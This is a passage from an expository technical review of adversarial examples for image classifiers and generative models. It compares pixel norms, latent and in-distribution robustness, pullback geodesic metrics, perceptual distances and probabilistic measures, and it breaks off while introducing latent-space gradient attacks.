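# Adversarial examples and generative models: how the size of a perturbation is defined and measured

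## Adversarial examples, generators and the manifold of images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image-recognition program labels a photograph "horse" and an altered copy "deer", although a person sees no difference between them. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the field back to the mid-2000s and credit its rapid growth to Szegedy and colleagues, who found pairs of images that looked the same to people but received different labels from neural networks.

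Whether an image has changed only slightly depends on how the change is measured. Researchers usually measure how much the pixel values changed. Generative models, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture, also make it possible to measure how far the image moved within the set of pictures that the model can produce.

The phrase "adversarial examples for generative models" can mean images that an attacker builds with a generative model to fool a classifier, or inputs that make the generative model itself fail, for instance by producing the wrong picture. The main subject here is images that fool a classifier, and attacks on generative models come up near the end.

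### Classifiers and pixel budgets

A classifier, written f, is a function that takes an image and returns one of K labels. Many of the experiments on adversarial examples use CIFAR-10, a set of colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so Krizhevsky, who distributes the dataset, stores an image as 3,072 numbers. An image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which the classifier divides into ten regions. An attacker looks for a small change to the image that moves the point into a different region.

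A norm measures the size of a perturbation as the length of a vector. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number, and the L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares. The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. On CIFAR-10 it is usually an L∞ norm of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each of an image's 3,072 values may change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, but all of them may change at once.

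The L2 and L∞ norms can give very different comparisons of the same two changes. Suppose every number in a 32×32 colour image changes by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 norm of that change is about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white changes three numbers by 1, which gives an L2 norm of about 1.73. The faint haze over the whole picture and the single white dot are therefore almost the same size under the L2 norm, but the dot is about 32 times larger under the L∞ norm.

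The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes it for the 8/255 budget. The attack starts from a small random perturbation and computes how the classifier's loss, a measure of its error on the correct label, would respond to a change in each pixel value. It then shifts every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues ran ten such steps on each training image and trained the network on the attacked images, a method known as adversarial training.

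Training classifiers to resist attack helps a good deal but leaves the problem open. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard falls from 94.78% accuracy to 0.0% under attack. The top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack after training that included 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the entries tested at a perturbation limit of 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found that the entries were also less accurate on unperturbed images, by 7.59 percentage points on average.

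### Generators

A generator, written g, is a function that maps a list of numbers to an image. The list is the latent code z, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space, which has dimension d. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a generator with d = 100 for CIFAR-10. To make an image, one draws 100 independent numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and feeds them through g, which returns 3,072 pixel values.

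Fawzi and colleagues use a toy generator with a single latent number and a two-number "image", g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz). As z varies, the output traces a circle, a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane, and nearly every point of the plane lies off it. Similarly, the outputs of a smooth generator with 100 latent numbers form at most a 100-dimensional surface inside the 3,072-dimensional space of pixel values. Researchers often assume that natural images also lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, called the manifold, and use the generator's set of outputs as a substitute for it. A change is on-manifold if the altered image still lies in that set, and off-manifold otherwise. Adding a grey speck to the corner of a scanned digit, where the dataset has only black, is an off-manifold change.

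A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains the generator g against a second network that is trained to distinguish g's outputs from real images. It produces sharp images from a Gaussian code, but a basic GAN cannot directly compute the code for a given photograph, so one has to search for it, a step called inversion. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that turns an image into a code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. A penalty during training keeps the codes close to a Gaussian. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) notes that GANs have difficulty covering the full variety of the data and that VAE samples look worse than GAN samples.

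Rombach and colleagues introduced latent diffusion, which uses two models. An autoencoder compresses an image into an array of numbers and reconstructs the image from that array. A diffusion model then learns which arrays are typical by learning to remove noise from them step by step. To make a new image, the diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes noise until it has a plausible array, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into an image.

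The arrays are so large because the autoencoder and the diffusion model share the work. A GAN's code must determine the whole picture and also follow a plain Gaussian, so it is short, seldom more than a few hundred numbers even for large images. The autoencoder in a latent diffusion model only has to drop detail that people would not notice, and the diffusion model does the rest. Rombach and colleagues also kept the array's two-dimensional layout, which the diffusion model can exploit, so they could compress mildly and preserve fine detail. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes for images of 256 by 256 pixels, which contain 196,608 numbers. The autoencoder of the original Stable Diffusion uses an array of 4 × 32 × 32, or 4,096 numbers. Those of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use 16,384. One recent design, RAE, uses 768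 × 16 × 16, which is as many numbers as the image contains. In tests for *SpeeDiff* (2026), reconstructions kept improving as the number of channels (values per position in the array) rose from 16 to 128, but large arrays made the diffusion model harder to train, and 32 channels gave the best overall results.

### What a generator can produce and what it is likely to produce

A generator accepts any code, including codes that would almost never be drawn. With d = 100, the average length of a Gaussian code is just under 10, and nearly every draw has a length between 8 and 12, but g will still return an image for a code of length 30. When Fawzi and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest differently labelled image "in distribution", they search over all codes, however improbable. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), by contrast, limited the codes in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and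 Generalization*. Their learned generators had ten latent numbers, and they kept each one between −2 and 2, where a standard Gaussian number falls about 95% of the time.

For latent diffusion, the distinction between what the decoder can output and what the diffusion model is likely to generate matters far more. Xu and colleagues averaged the array for a real image with the nearest array from another image and decoded the result. When the autoencoder was trained purely for reconstruction, the decoded pictures were often invalid as images, so the decoder can produce invalid images. Where the array holds as many numbers as the picture, as in RAE, counting dimensions rules out no images. Staying on the manifold of a latent diffusion model must therefore mean staying among the arrays to which the diffusion model assigns high probability, and a search over everything the decoder can output does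 not ensure that.

### When a changed image counts as adversarial

Here x is the original image and x′ is the changed one. Researchers use three conditions, which are no longer equivalent once the change is large enough to alter what the image shows.

Fawzi and colleagues require only that the classifier's label changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x). This condition doesn't depend on the true label, so they can measure robustness on any number of unlabelled generated images. Stutz and colleagues require that the classifier mislabels x′ and that x′ has the same true label as x. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, require that x′ lies in the classifier's error region, the set of images it mislabels. The true label of x′ may then differ from that of x.

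Suppose a classifier correctly labels a handwritten 5, and we lengthen the bottom stroke until it starts to curl into the loop of a 6. There are four possible outcomes.

| A person sees | The classifier's label | Label changes | Error, true label kept | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 6 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | 5 | no | no | yes |
| 6 | 8 | yes | no | yes |

In the row where both the person and the classifier move to 6, the classifier is correct, but the label-change condition still counts the image as adversarial. A perfect classifier would give this result every time a 5 turned into a 6. Diochnos and colleagues show formally that a classifier that always agrees with the truth has infinite robustness under the error-region condition but may have little under the label-change condition. A proof that small steps can change any classifier's label therefore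 does not prove that any classifier makes mistakes.

The row where the classifier stays at 5 shows the opposite case, in which the classifier fails by not reacting. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such images invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They demonstrated the failure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network that had been proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. They altered digits by hand within that limit so that people would read them differently, and the network's label matched the human one on only 12% of the altered digits. This result does not carry over directly to photographs, because 0.4 is nearly thirteen times 8/255 and thin white strokes on black make digits easy to redraw. However, Bartoldson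 and colleagues estimated from a small study with human judges that roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label.

The conditions also differ when the classifier mislabels the original image. If it labels the 5 as a 6, the unchanged image already meets the error-region condition, whereas a small change that corrects the label to 5 is adversarial under the label-change condition.

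All of these definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original and no change within the budget can alter the true label. Pixel benchmarks assume that the label cannot change when they score the attacked image against the original's label. They do so because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, one usually cannot measure the error-region condition, since perturbed images have no labels of their own. Generators partly solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues model each class with its own generator, and Stutz and colleagues train a separate encoder and decoder per class, so any output of the generator for 5s counts as a 5. This label is only as reliable as the generator, which may well draw something that people would call a 6.

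### Attacks, certificates and theorems

For a given classifier and image, there is a smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists. Researchers can rarely compute this distance exactly, but published work gives upper and lower bounds on it.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest adversarial distance for one classifier. If PGD finds an adversarial image at distance 0.02, the smallest distance is 0.02 or less. A failed attack doesn't prove that there is no adversarial image within the distance searched, because a better attack may find one. On RobustBench, a network called MeanSparse had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%.

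A certificate proves that one classifier's label stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set. This gives a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which must be larger than the set allows. At 8/255, one small network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, so its true accuracy against the strongest possible attack lies between the two. The tradeoff is low accuracy on clean images, at only 44.73%.

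A theorem like the one Fawzi and colleagues proved gives an upper bound, for every classifier, on the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label. It assumes that images come from a smooth generator with a Gaussian code. Applied to a CIFAR-10 generator, it implies that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of images can change label under a perturbation no larger than a tenth of a typical image's norm. The smallest perturbation for an actual network may be far below this bound. The bound counts any change in the classifier's label, so some of these perturbations may also change what the image shows, for example by turning a 5 into a real 6.

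## Ways of measuring the size of a perturbation

When a generator is available, an attacker can search all images or only those the generator can produce, and the perturbation's size can be measured in pixels or in the generator's latent codes. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same image and about which defences work.

### Unconstrained, in-distribution and latent robustness

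Fawzi and colleagues define three distances for an image x = g(z) that the generator g makes from a code z. They call each distance a robustness because a larger value means an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the classifier's label.

Unconstrained robustness is the size of the smallest pixel change δ, of any kind, that changes the label:

r_unc(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

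In-distribution robustness is also a distance in pixels, but the altered image must be one that the generator can produce. The attacker therefore chooses a change ζ to the code:

r_in(x) = min ‖g(z + ζ) − x‖ over all ζ with f(g(z + ζ)) ≠ f(x)

Latent robustness is the length of the change to the code itself:

r_Z(z) = min ‖ζ‖₂ over all ζ with f(g(z + ζ)) ≠ f(g(z))

Unconstrained robustness can never exceed in-distribution robustness. Let x′ be the nearest image to x that the generator can produce and that has a different label, so its distance from x is r_in(x). The unconstrained minimum is taken over all images with a different label, including x′, so it is at most r_in(x). It can be smaller because it also covers images that the generator cannot produce.

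Latent robustness has different units from the other two measures, so comparing them requires knowing roughly how much the image changes when the code changes. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the image moves by at most L for each unit the code moves, then r_in(x) ≤ L · r_Z(z). Latent robustness is also a property of the code rather than the image, because two codes can produce the same image but lie at different distances from the nearest code with another label.

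The length of a perturbation is hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of the vectors being perturbed. Fawzi and colleagues divide pixel distances by the average length of a generated image, E‖g(z)‖, and latent distances by the average length of a code, E‖z‖₂. For a Gaussian code of d numbers, E‖z‖₂ lies between √(d−1) and √d, so with d = 100 a latent change of length 0.03 has a normalised size of 0.003. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2021) divides latent lengths by √d instead, which has almost the same effect. Its generators for handwritten digits use codes of 64 numbers and its generator for faces uses 511, so a latent change of length 2 is a quarter of the length of a typical digit code but less than a tenth of the length of a typical face code.

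Normalising a pixel distance is less straightforward, because the length of an image depends on which colour has the value zero. For example, an image of a digit might have 80 white pixels and 704 black ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the image has length 8.9, and a perturbation of length 1 is 11% of that. If they run from −1 to 1, as they do for many generators, the same perturbation has length 2 and the image has length 28, so the ratio falls to 7%. Normalised pixel sizes are therefore comparable only between experiments that encode colours in the same way.

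The choice among the three distances can change how good a defence looks. Fawzi and colleagues attacked two networks of the same type on generated CIFAR-10 images, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. For each distance, they reported the normalised perturbation size within which their attack could change the network's label for a quarter of the images. Adversarial training raised the unconstrained distance tenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.002. It raised the in-distribution distance only from 0.0059 to 0.0083 and the latent distance from 0.0030 to 0.0036, so it mostly protected the network against changes that the generator cannot make.

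### One point on a circle

The circle generator, g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), is simple enough that every distance can be worked out by hand. Suppose a classifier labels a point A if its angle from the horizontal axis is under 90 degrees and its distance from the centre is under 1.05, and labels it B otherwise. The starting point is (1, 0), which has the code z = 0 and the label A.

If any direction is allowed, the shortest way to change the label is to move straight outwards to (1.05, 0), a distance of 0.05. That point is not on the circle, so the generator cannot produce it. The nearest points on the circle with the label B are (0, 1) and its mirror image (0, −1). Each is √2 ≈ 1.41 away in a straight line and a quarter of the circumference, π/2 ≈ 1.57, away along the circle. The code of (0, 1) is z = 0.25, so the latent distance is 0.25.

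A second generator, g′(z′) = g(z′/10), stretches the latent coordinate by a factor of ten. It traces the same circle of images and the classifier is unchanged, but the code for (0, 1) is now 2.5 instead of 0.25.

| How one measures | Nearest point labelled B | Size with g | Size with g′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction in the plane (unconstrained) | (1.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Straight line to a point on the circle (in-distribution) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
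| Along the circle | (0, 1) | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Change in the code (latent) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The unconstrained distance is so small only because of the classifier's rule about the radius. The rule has no effect on any point of the circle, so tests on generated images would never reveal it. Without the rule, the nearest points labelled B would lie on the vertical axis, and the unconstrained distance would be 1.

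### What a fixed Gaussian prior settles

The stretched generator g′ needs a different prior (the distribution from which codes are drawn) to match g, but the designers of most generators fix the prior, nearly always as a standard Gaussian. If z′ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, g′ no longer makes the same images with the same probabilities as g. Its angles have a standard deviation of 36 degrees, so its points crowd around (1, 0), whereas g spreads its points almost evenly round the circle. Dividing the perturbation's size by the typical code length would also have removed the problem in this example, since a tenfold stretch makes the typical code ten times as long. That doesn't help when only some of the latent coordinates are stretched, but a fixed prior rules out that case as well.

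A Gaussian distribution of latent codes looks the same from every direction, so one can also rotate all the codes and build the opposite rotation into the generator without changing any image. The rotation preserves L2 lengths but changes L∞ lengths. Stutz and colleagues, for example, let each of ten latent numbers change by up to 0.3. Changing all ten by 0.3 stays within this budget and has an L2 length of 0.95. A rotation that lines this change up with one axis turns it into a change of 0.95 in a single number, about three times the budget. An L∞ budget in latent space therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

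With a nonlinear generator, even the L2 distance between the codes of two images can change while the distribution of generated images stays the same. For example, a code of two numbers is a point on a plane, which can be rotated about the origin by an angle that grows smoothly from zero at radius 1 to 180 degrees at radius 2. This twist preserves areas and the length of every code, so the twisted codes follow the same Gaussian. A generator that first undoes the twist therefore makes the same images with the same probabilities. But the codes for two of those images move from (1, 0) and (2, 0), which are 1 apart, to (1, 0) and (−2, 0), which are 3 apart.

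The circle example has a similar problem. A generator that makes ten turns for each unit of z, (cos 20πz, sin 20πz), needs a change of only 0.025 in z to get from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a tenth of what the original generator needs. With standard Gaussian codes, both generators spread their points evenly round the circle to within one part in a hundred million, so no one could tell them apart using any practical sample of images.

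A fixed prior does reliably show which codes are typical. Buzhinsky and colleagues use it to keep perturbations from making codes improbable. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number of a code raises the variance of each number from 1 to 1 + σ². For a code of 100 numbers and σ = 1, the typical length would grow from 10 to about 14, well outside the range of nearly all draws from the prior. They therefore divide the noisy code by √(1 + σ²), which restores the original Gaussian distribution.

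Their attack on the code works in the same way. It first shrinks the code towards the centre of latent space and then searches a ball around the shrunken version. Size is measured from the shrunken code, so even a perturbation of length zero changes the picture slightly. In their experiments, the shrinking moved pictures towards an average member of the class.

### Length along the generator's surface

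Changing the latent coordinate did not change distances along the circle. The same idea works for any smooth generator if we measure a step in latent space by how much it changes the image.

Suppose the code moves from z to z + ζ, where ζ is tiny. The image then changes by approximately Jζ. Here J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the generator's partial derivatives, with one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent number. For CIFAR-10 and 100 latent numbers, it has 3,072 rows and 100 columns. Next, choose a matrix G that assigns a squared length vᵀGv to any small image change v. If G is the identity matrix, the result is the sum of the squared pixel changes, the ordinary L2 rule. Other matrices give more weight to some changes than to others. Putting v = Jζ into this rule gives

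(Jζ)ᵀ G (Jζ) = ζᵀ (JᵀGJ) ζ

The matrix JᵀGJ, called the pullback metric, is only 100 × 100 in this example. It gives the squared length of a small latent step, measured by the step's effect on the image.

J differs from one code to the next, so for a longer move one has to add up many small steps. Let γ(t) be a path through latent space, with t running from 0 to 1, and let γ′(t) be its velocity. The length of the path is

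length(γ) = ∫₀¹ √( γ′(t)ᵀ (JᵀGJ) γ′(t) ) dt

where J and G take their values at the current point of the path. The shortest path between two codes is a geodesic, and its length is the geodesic distance.

For the circle with G as the identity, JᵀJ = 4π² at every code, so one unit of z covers a distance of 2π. Moving from 0 to 0.25 covers 2π × 0.25 = 1.57. The stretched generator covers 0.2π per unit, but z has to change by 2.5. The fast one covers 20π per unit, and z has to change by 0.025. The distance is 1.57 in both cases.

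This holds in general, because any relabelling of the codes changes J and γ′ in ways that cancel. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) concludes that latent space should not be treated as an ordinary flat space, because the codes are arbitrary. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (2021) makes the same point for pairs of codes. The straight-line distance between the codes of two images generally changes with the parametrisation, while the pullback distance stays the same if the generators produce the same surface.

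*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about generators that never map two codes to the same image and whose Jacobian always has full rank. If two such models give the same distribution over the same set of images, they agree on all path lengths, angles and volumes under the pullback metric. They can agree on straight-line latent distances only if the surface formed by the images has no intrinsic curvature, which is true of a rolled-up sheet of paper but not of a sphere.

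Syrota and colleagues also tested how much latent distances change when a model is retrained. They trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. One experiment used three classes of MNIST digits and a two-number code, and the other used photographs of faces and a 64-number code. In both, geodesic distances varied less from model to model, relative to their average size, than straight-line distances did. The face model did not have to meet the theorem's condition that different codes give different images, so the advantage does not seem to depend on that condition. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that found straight-line latent distances stable enough to be useful.

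Path length also differs from in-distribution robustness, which measures the straight-line distance between two points on the surface, even if the line leaves the surface. If a generator traced the letter C, its two tips would be close together by in-distribution distance and far apart along the curve. With the L2 norm on images, the unconstrained distance is never larger than the in-distribution distance, which is never larger than the path length. For the point on the circle, the three distances are 0.05, 1.41 and 1.57.

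Finding a geodesic means solving an optimisation problem for every pair of images, whereas a straight-line distance takes only a subtraction and a sum. A geodesic can also cross regions of latent space that contain no training images, where the generator's output is unreliable. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* argues that the generator should be random and that the metric should account for its uncertainty. With the metrics it studies, the shortest paths bend towards the codes of training images. Syrota and colleagues trained eight decoders together for a similar reason.

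### Distances that follow what people see

A pullback metric makes distances independent of the latent coordinates, but they still depend on G, the rule for comparing images. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most data come with units of measurement, which makes G easier to choose. For photographs the units are brightness levels, which are not enough to determine G. For example, if a 32 × 32 image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range. The L2 size of the change is 55.4, the largest possible for an image of that size, but a viewer sees the same stripes.

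Using the identity matrix for G carries this fault into latent space. The generator cannot produce most noise patterns, but among the changes it can produce, the metric still treats a shift of the whole subject as large and a small, meaningful edit as tiny. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to an input that would have led to a different prediction, such as a change to a photograph of a cat that makes a classifier label it a dog. The search for one minimises the same kind of formula as the search for an adversarial example, so with a poor distance it returns an imperceptible adversarial change instead of a useful explanation.

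One alternative is to compare the features of the two images, the numbers that the inner layers of a neural network compute from them. Zaher and colleagues object that an ordinary classifier's features are themselves open to attack. A change that nobody can see may shift the features a long way, so a distance based on them has the same weakness as the classifier under study. They use a network with adversarial training, which has learned not to react strongly to small pixel changes. Let h_k(x) be the output of layer k for image x, let J_k be the Jacobian of that layer with respect to the image, and let N_k be the number of values in the layer. Their metric on images is

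G_R(x) = Σ_k (1/N_k) J_kᵀ J_k

The factor 1/N_k prevents large layers from dominating the sum. Pulling G_R back through the generator gives the metric JᵀG_RJ, under which a latent direction is long if moving along it changes the robust network's features quickly.

There is no need to compute these large matrices, because the squared speed along a path under this metric equals the weighted sum, over layers, of the squared speed at which the features change. Zaher and colleagues replace the path with a chain of codes, generate an image from each, run the images through the robust network and add up the squared differences between the features of neighbouring images. Minimising this total gives an approximate geodesic. Paths between photographs of animals changed more smoothly under this metric than under pixel distance or an ordinary network's features.

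A pullback metric is exact only for infinitesimal changes. *Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) measured how quickly it becomes inaccurate for image networks by moving images in random directions by increasing amounts and comparing the squared change in the features with the value that JᵀJ predicts. For every trained network, the two agreed for small moves. For larger moves, the ratio of the actual squared change to the predicted one rose above 1, peaked and then fell. Adversarial training moved that peak to perturbations 10 to 30 times larger, mainly because it reduced the predicted squared response about 2,000-fold. Zaher and colleagues largely avoid the error when they search for a path, because they add up many short steps. But some of the distances they report between an original and its counterfactual apply the metric at the original to the whole jump,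 so those distances are less reliable.

The robust network may also fail to register changes that people notice. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that are small in pixels, including a few that matter to people. The digit classifier in the previous section is an extreme case, since its label stayed the same while people saw a different digit. A metric built on such a network would assign a small distance to two digits that people read differently.

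Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, also compares network features. To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through a network trained for image recognition and rescales the features at each position to unit length. It then takes the squared differences, weights each channel, averages over positions and sums over layers. The researchers fitted the weights to the judgements of people who saw an image patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. LPIPS compares two images directly, so it needs no generator and no path.

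LPIPS relies on ordinary network features, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. A version called R-LPIPS uses adversarial training to reduce this vulnerability, and its scores can lead to a different conclusion. When Zaher and colleagues scored two older methods on animal photographs, one method's images were clearly closer to the originals by LPIPS (0.61 against 0.85, where lower is closer), but the two methods were nearly equal by R-LPIPS (0.68 against 0.67).

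### How much of a ball is adversarial

All of these measures give the distance to the nearest failure. Another approach fixes a ball around the image, meaning all perturbations up to a chosen size, and asks how much of it leads to failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of an image with true label y as the probability that the classifier is right after a random perturbation δ:

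PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for random δ of size at most γ

The result depends on how one draws δ, for example uniformly from the ball or from a Gaussian. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same idea as a compromise between average performance and the worst case, in which a classifier has to withstand most but not all perturbations.

This share depends heavily on the number of dimensions. On the circle's two-dimensional plane, about 20% of the perturbations of length up to 0.1 move the point (1, 0) past the radius of 1.05 and change its label. Now suppose the input is an image with 3,072 values, and the label changes wherever one particular direction exceeds 0.05. The nearest failure is still 0.05 away, but the failing share drops below one in 10¹⁹⁰, because almost every random vector in a high-dimensional ball is nearly perpendicular to any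 given direction. Random sampling would never find a failure, while gradient descent could find one in a few steps. High probabilistic robustness is therefore good evidence that a model resists random noise, but almost no evidence that it resists an attacker.

The evidence on how robustness to worst-case perturbations relates to robustness to random ones is mixed. *PRBench* compares 229 trained models and reports that adversarial training usually improves both, often more than methods designed for random perturbations do. Those methods did not improve worst-case robustness as much, but they kept higher accuracy on clean images.

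In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) wanted a way to count perturbations that is still meaningful for an attacker. They imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its accuracy under a strong attack would be zero, the same as with no defence, because the attacker needs only one successful perturbation per image. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is the average size of the region an attacker has to search before finding a successful perturbation.

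For an L2 budget, they pick a random direction and find the narrowest cone around it that contains a successful perturbation. For an L∞ budget, they start with a random pattern in which every value goes up or down by the full ε, then let the attacker reset a growing number of values, in random order, until an attack succeeds. In both cases, they search with a version of PGD restricted to the region and average the results over about 100 random starts. If k successful patterns are scattered at random among the 2ⁿ possible ones, the L∞ sparsity, or the number of values the attacker must reset, is roughly n − log₂ k, so it falls by about one each time the number of successes doubles.

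On CIFAR-10, this measure distinguished cases that accuracy under attack does not. Most defences that strong attacks had broken did not reduce the number of harmful perturbations. Ordinary data augmentation reduced it even without adversarial training, but too little to change accuracy under attack. The strongest networks often gained accuracy by removing the last few harmful perturbations around images that were already nearly safe.

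Sparsity is only a proxy for the number of successful patterns, because it also depends on where they lie. Olivier and Raj give the example of a classifier that fails whenever the change to one particular pixel value is positive, so half of all patterns succeed. But half the random starts make that change negative, and from those the attacker has to free about half of the image's values on average before reaching the one that matters. For a CIFAR-10 image, the average sparsity would be about 768, whereas the formula for scattered successes gives about 1.

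The same approach works in latent space. Buzhinsky and colleagues add their length-preserving noise to the latent code of a real image, generate pictures from the noisy codes and report the share that the classifier labels correctly. In their experiments, random noise rarely caused errors, as it rarely does in pixel space.

### The measures compared

*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) splits the pixel budget into changes along the manifold and changes perpendicular to it. On a circle, these would be moving around it and moving directly away from it. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) limits the L2 or L∞ norm of the latent change on CIFAR-10. Its generator is a normalising flow, an invertible network whose latent code has as many numbers as the image. Every image therefore has a code, so only the size of the latent budget keeps the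 attack near natural images.

| Measure | What it permits | What it leaves out | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm, unconstrained | Any image within the budget | Whether the image is natural, and how visible the change is | RobustBench; Fawzi and colleagues |
| Pixel norm, in-distribution | Any image that the generator can produce | How probable the image is, and how visible the change is | Fawzi and colleagues; *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* |
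| Latent norm | Any image whose code is close to the original code | How much the image changes, and whether its true label does | Stutz and colleagues; Buzhinsky and colleagues; *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows* |
| Path length with pixel distance | Any image, at the cost of the shortest path to it along the surface | How visible the change is | Syrota and colleagues |
| Path length with robust features | The same, with features in place of pixels | Changes to which the robust network does not react | Zaher and colleagues |
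| LPIPS | Any image, natural or not | Whether the image is natural, and attacks on the feature network | Zaher and colleagues, to compare finished images |
| Share of a ball | A proportion of failures | The nearest failure, if it is rare | *PRBench* |
| Adversarial sparsity | Any perturbation of the full allowed size | How far away the nearest failure is | Olivier and Raj |

### Latent norms and the true label

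Stutz and colleagues argue that a limit on the latent change is far more meaningful than a limit on the pixel change. They set the same limit, an L∞ norm of 0.3, in pixel space and in latent space and compared how the results looked. The pixel attack produced patterns that look like random noise, while the latent attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, or changed the thickness of a stroke. Fawzi and colleagues similarly argue that the numbers in a latent code tend to control features such as lighting or the shape of an object, so the latent distance measures how much of that content an attacker has to alter.

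This argument is convincing about the kind of change, but it does not establish that equal latent distances are equal amounts of change. One of their datasets consists of letters that a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates, and the latent code contains the settings. Shifts run from −0.2 to 0.2 and rotations from −90 to 90 degrees. A budget of 0.3 on the raw settings would allow a shift of three quarters of the whole range but a rotation of only 17 degrees (0.3 radians). The budget is meaningful only if the settings are put on a common scale, and training a generator sets that scale implicitly.

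A latent norm also gives no guarantee that the true label survives. Stutz and colleagues say so themselves. They therefore write the requirement that x′ keeps the true label y as a separate condition:

f(x′) ≠ y, and p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′

Here p is the true distribution of images and labels, which is unknown for real photographs. In practice, the class-specific decoder that generates an image determines its label. Each class therefore has its own latent space, so a distance of 0.3 among the 5s may not be the same amount of change as 0.3 among the 6s.

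When a single generator covers all classes, an attack on its latent space can easily change an image's true class. *MAD-VAE* (2020) discusses an attack that searches the latent space of a defence model for MNIST digits while keeping the L2 distance to the original image within a budget. The resulting images often looked like a different digit, so in many cases the classifier's "adversarial" label was correct. The paper leaves this as an open problem and warns that adversarial training on such images would teach a classifier wrong labels. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) likewise states that an on-manifold attack needs extra constraints to preserve the label. Because generator-based examples have no pixel bound, that paper also studies an attack that limits the pixel norm and changes the image only within a flat subspace that approximates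 the data.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, could measure how often an attack changes the true label, because a program draws their images and can compute the label exactly. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. They attacked the code for each image with L2 budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8 and recomputed the true label after every attack. Larger budgets changed the label more often. The attack was most effective at a budget of 0.075, where accuracy fell from 98.75% to 94.8%. Larger budgets were less effective because a curve that had moved a long way was often easier to classify under its new label. An evaluation that kept the old labels would have counted many of those correct answers as successful attacks.

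## How on-manifold adversarial examples are searched for

A latent budget defines which codes an attacker may use, but the attacker still has to find one whose generated image the classifier mislabels. Published search methods differ in how they explore the generator's outputs and in whether they limit the change in the code, the change in the pixels, or neither.

### Gradient steps on the code

The most direct method applies PGD to the code instead of the pixels. The attacker first finds a code z whose generated image g(z) resembles the original x. The attacker then looks for a change ζ to the code that makes the classifier's loss on the correct label y as large as possible:

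maximise loss(f(g(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

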